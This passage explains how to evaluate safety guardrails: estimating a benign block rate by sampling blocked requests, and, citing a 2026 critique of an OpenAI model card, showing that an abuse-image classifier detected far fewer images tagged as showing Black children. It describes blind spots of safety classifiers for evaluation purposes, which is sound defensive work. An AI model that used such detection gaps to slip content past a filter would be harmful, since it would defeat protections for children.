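If a guardrail blocks 1.2% of requests and reviewers find that 90% of a random sample of those were harmless, the benign block rate is about 1.1%, just over a 1% limit. Reviewing blocked requests also works for new kinds of traffic and doesn't require stored prompts. It doesn't measure missed attacks, which are scattered among the requests that passed.

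OpenAI's model card also shows why the labelled reserve should record more than the type of attack. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, the average score for images tagged as showing Black children would be 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than for the other groups. An overall detection rate would hide most of that difference, as would any check that uses only harmless images. Rodriguez and colleagues add that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their products do better.
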